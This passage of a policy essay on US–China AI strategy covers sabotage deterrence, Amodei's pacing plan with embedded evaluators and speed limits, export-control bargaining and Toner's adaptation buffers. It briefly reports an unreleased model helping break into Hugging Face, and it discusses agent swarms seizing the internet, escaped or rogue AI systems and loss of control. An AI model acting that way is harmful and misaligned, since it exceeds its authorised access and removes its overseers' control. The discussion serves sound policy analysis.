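- **Escalation.** If sabotage only delays a project, a government that believes its survival is at stake will continue. Its rival must then threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and the risk of war rises.

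Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts expect automated research to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to act. They argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested this by taking down the US power grid. They also think delay is useful in itself. A country that has to protect its data centres against sabotage has less money for research, and if it refuses to stop after repeated warnings, others learn what it intends.

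Their broader reply is that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. States would have reasons to attack one another's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM, and agreed warnings and gradual steps would make the attacks less sudden. This is persuasive as a criticism of racing but less so as a defence of the proposal, because the steps work only if governments interpret them correctly. A government might mistake limited sabotage for the start of a larger attack, especially if the same intrusion could also have disabled military systems.

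Sabotage also conflicts with the wide-lead strategy in practice. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, but a country that wants to keep its lead has to protect its weights and methods as well as it can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if strong protection stopped covert sabotage and hacking from working, only missiles would be left as a threat, and the balance would become dangerously unstable.

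Abecassis would move the red lines much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have more time to respond, but they would also give up much of what AI might offer. Each would need to know how many chips the other had and where it kept them. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that deterrence would work better with inspections of data centres and chips that report their location. They doubt that governments will build such a system without a strong reason, and think the threat of sabotage could give them one.

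## Using a lead to obtain an agreement, and preparing for diffusion

A country could also push a rival towards inspections without sabotage, by keeping it short of chips, staying well ahead, and offering to ease the pressure in return for limits on both countries. Supporters see a wide lead as a means to an agreement. Others expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments sign, and would use the months before that happens to prepare.

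### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei has made the best-known attempt to combine a lead with restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explained that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023. The models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone seriously, so safety researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants to slow down because current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He is also more worried, and warned after the Hugging Face break-in that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

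The first step is for AI companies to embed evaluators from organisations such as the testing group METR. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as the company's own risk staff, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to match it.

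Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Aditya Sinha, a columnist, objects in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators, contracts them and keeps a narrow power to redact. The blogger Zvi adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them all the access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property. This weakens the rest of Amodei's plan, which relies on the evaluators to verify any later promise to slow down.

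In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. American companies would need an antitrust waiver to do this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

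The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. With a 90-day wait, models could pass their gains to the next generation at most about four times a year, compared with 26 times under Anthropic's rule. Older models could keep helping during the wait, so a company would lose less time than the rule suggests. The speed limit is a milder form of the nine-month rule that AI Futures Project proposed.

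The third step is coordination with China, and Sinha counts four levels in it:

1. A ban on AI assistance for biological weapons.
2. Tests of powerful models before release, covering hacking, biology and alignment.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement in both countries.
4. A full pause, which Amodei thinks unlikely because compliance would be extremely hard to verify.

Amodei models the third level on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped long-range missiles. Sinha replies that satellites can count missiles but not measure the speed of research. He also points to the 1963 test ban, which left out underground explosions because nobody could detect them from a distance. By that precedent, a first agreement would limit something inspectors can count, such as chips or the largest training runs, before anyone tried to limit the speed of research.

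Countries outside the two blocs have their own complaint. Sinha notes that every instrument for slowing China would also slow India. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the dangers are as large as Amodei describes, a coalition of democracies cannot govern them alone. It calls for a United Nations process on verification that gives a central place to the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks.

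### A lead of months and a plan of years

Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he warns that those projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" and, if they avoided disaster, could dominate democracies militarily. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he therefore asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He would keep the export controls in place while the two governments talked.

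In November, he put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his second essay. Under his rule, the United States could delay a dangerous capability by only that long, however gradually it slowed down. Most of that range falls short of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. The plan needs either a much longer lead, such as the 12 to 24 months Anthropic thought possible in May, or slower progress in China.

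Even without an agreement, China might slow down if the United States did, because it would have less to copy. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, calls this speculation. Zvi thinks the United States can safely slow down for longer than Amodei does, because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

The timing is harder to defend. According to The Indian Express, Amodei argued that widening the lead over three to five years could give both countries more room to negotiate limits. But he also fears that a swarm capable of seizing the internet could emerge within a year. If both estimates are right, the lead will be most useful in negotiations years after the danger arrives. Only the evaluators, the domestic rules and perhaps a narrow agreement could come in time.

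### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose using the lead more directly. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to hold back China's AI development and to trade that power for a deal that binds both sides.

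The threat makes refusing a deal worse for Beijing, which could then expect to fall further behind each year. Washington's natural tools are those that advocates of a wide lead already recommend: limits on chips, chipmaking machines, rented compute and distillation. Using all of them might lengthen the lead to about 16 months, but the threat would be much weaker if the sceptics are right about distillation.

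Amodei would keep the export controls in place throughout the talks, whereas trading them for a slowdown would require Washington to ease them. If Washington sold China advanced chips in return for a promise to slow down, China would keep the chips even if the agreement collapsed, and the United States would have lost much of its advantage in compute. Washington could reduce this risk by renting China compute, which it can cut off, and by expanding access in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying.

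China can also put pressure on the United States. It has already used its control of rare earths to block an extension of US sanctions, and it could respond to tighter chip controls in the same way. Each government would then be offering to ease its pressure in exchange for the other doing the same. They might still reach a deal, but the terms would favour the United States less than one would expect from its lead in AI.

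Washington would also have to make the offer believable. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there had been "very little agreement" on the goal of the export controls, since people could support them just to hurt China. Officials who want to hold China back indefinitely would resist trading the controls for a treaty, and Chinese negotiators would know it. The throttling also depends on American companies that lose sales because of it. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to discipline US firms operating in China because their commercial ties there were too deep.

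### Whether pressure brings a rival to the table

Both plans assume that China will become more willing to accept limits as it falls behind. Gan's payoffs show when that would be true. Suppose a treaty would give China 40% of strategic control and the United States 60%. Each government compares its share with what it expects from a continued race, allowing for the risk of catastrophe. The table keeps Gan's other numbers, including a 10% risk of catastrophe under the treaty.

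| Risk that both governments see in racing | China signs if it expects less than this share from the race | The US signs if it expects China to get more than this share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 23% |
| 20% | 67% | 11% |
| 30% | 80% | Any share |

Chip controls lower the share China can expect, which makes China more likely to sign an agreement but the United States less likely. If neither government saw any extra danger in racing, the United States would prefer to keep racing once it expected to hold China's share below 23%. Controls that work too well can therefore end US interest in the agreement they were meant to secure. Fear of the race makes both governments more willing to sign, and at a 30% risk the United States would sign even if it were sure of winning.

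Sinha describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that supports this emphasis on fear. Its inputs are the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. Sinha says this ends when the follower sees catastrophe as more harmful, not when the supply of chips shrinks. He complains that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

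In the model, agreement becomes less likely as the prize for winning grows, which also suggests that triumphant language does damage. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, gives Beijing reason to assume that the prize is as large as possible.

China's first response to Amodei supports the view that pressure hardens a rival's position. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, and that a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. But a government that may soon have to bargain has good reason to appear unmoved by pressure. Pressure has not stopped the two governments from agreeing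 on an incident channel or meeting again in November, though it has not yet brought any limit on AI development.

The other obstacle is in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a US think tank that quotes him, wants the administration to ask China to help define what security threat would require both countries to slow down. Unless the United States is willing to restrain itself too, it can't offer a mutual deal, and China would be right to treat the controls simply as competition.

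China Focus argues against waiting for a wider lead before seeking an agreement. About two dozen laboratories in the two countries now work at the frontier, most of them with ties to the state, and governments can still shape the institutions around them. China Focus expects this to become harder as commercial networks grow. A wide lead might secure better terms later, but by then an agreement may have to cover more companies, and there may be more chips to locate.

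### Preparations that suit several strategies

IFP recommends steps the United States could take before this dispute is settled. It considers the danger from automated AI research plausible but uncertain. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup. IFP therefore looks for policies that aim to prevent serious and irreversible harm, hardly slow the use of existing AI, would be worth having even if the danger proved small, and do not create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

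Some of its 23 recommendations are meant to keep the government better informed. Companies would publish evidence of how far AI has automated their research, and Congress would legislate on incident reports and whistleblower protection. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would get at least $84 million a year. Intelligence agencies would collect more on foreign AI projects and find ways to monitor compute without a foreign government's help. These measures would help to police a treaty, but they are just as necessary for Amodei's plan, because a country cannot safely slow down by the length of its lead without knowing how long that lead is.

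IFP also wants guidelines for protecting weights from theft, first tried out in a government facility, and more spending on cybersecurity and defences against disease to make attacks less harmful. The verification research it proposes would shorten the years of preparation that a treaty needs. It wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

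IFP's list is less neutral where it aims to extend the American lead to gain "time and leverage", through tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, more electricity and easier construction of data centres. MIRI, which wants to limit and count the world's chips, would probably regret a larger stock of them, and Beijing would see the controls as more containment. The recommendations on transparency, verification and resilience are easier to defend to someone who rejects the race.

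### Adaptation buffers

Resilience is useful even if controls and treaties both fail. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that as the number of developers grows, controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible. They recommend also working on adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

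Toner applies this to fast catch-up in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a response to the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that the threat is real but thinks the proposal wrongly treats two kinds of target alike. A frontier target concerns the most capable system at any moment, which always takes enormous amounts of compute. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, and the cost of reaching it falls every year.

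Toner compares AI to nuclear weapons in a world where building one takes less uranium each year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that an AI task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* similarly argues that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

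Toner calls the period between a frontier model first gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples, since she is not an expert in either field.

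Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a dangerous capability, which Toner supports as a temporary measure. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. If such trials gave six months' warning before a frontier model reached the danger level, and open-weight models followed seven months later, defenders would have 13 months to prepare.

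For hacking, the lag AISI measured gives defenders a buffer of four to seven months if they get no early warning. That may be enough for a skilled team like Firefox's. But a small hospital or water company has old equipment and few security staff, and may not be able to install even the fixes that others write for it before attackers get an equally good model. The policy therefore needs to provide money and staff for the weakest organisations as well as early access for the strongest.

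### Dangers that arrive before diffusion

Toner does not claim that adaptation will be enough. If AI advanced very quickly, governments might face several new kinds of attack at once, along with economic disruption and international crises. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Restraint at the frontier would help, because a slower leader gives defenders more time before each new danger appears.

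More fundamentally, a buffer may not protect people from loss of control. It protects them from the second user of a capability, but an AI system that escapes its developer may be the first user. When OpenAI's unreleased research model helped to break into Hugging Face, no other developer had copied it, and defenders outside OpenAI did not know what it could do.

Some preparations would still help. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, from Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, raises the fear that AI will design deadly viruses, and suggests that it may hardly matter whether a cult, a lone individual or a rogue AI system releases them. Vaccines and protective equipment would work in each case, and better-defended networks would slow an escaped agent as well as a criminal. But a system much more capable than its makers could look for a weakness that nobody had prepared for.

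Toner excludes the danger from machines more capable than people from her argument, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with such machines. She is more open to controls at the frontier. She thinks export controls could realistically reduce the number of developers able to train the largest models, and that features built into chips might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement.
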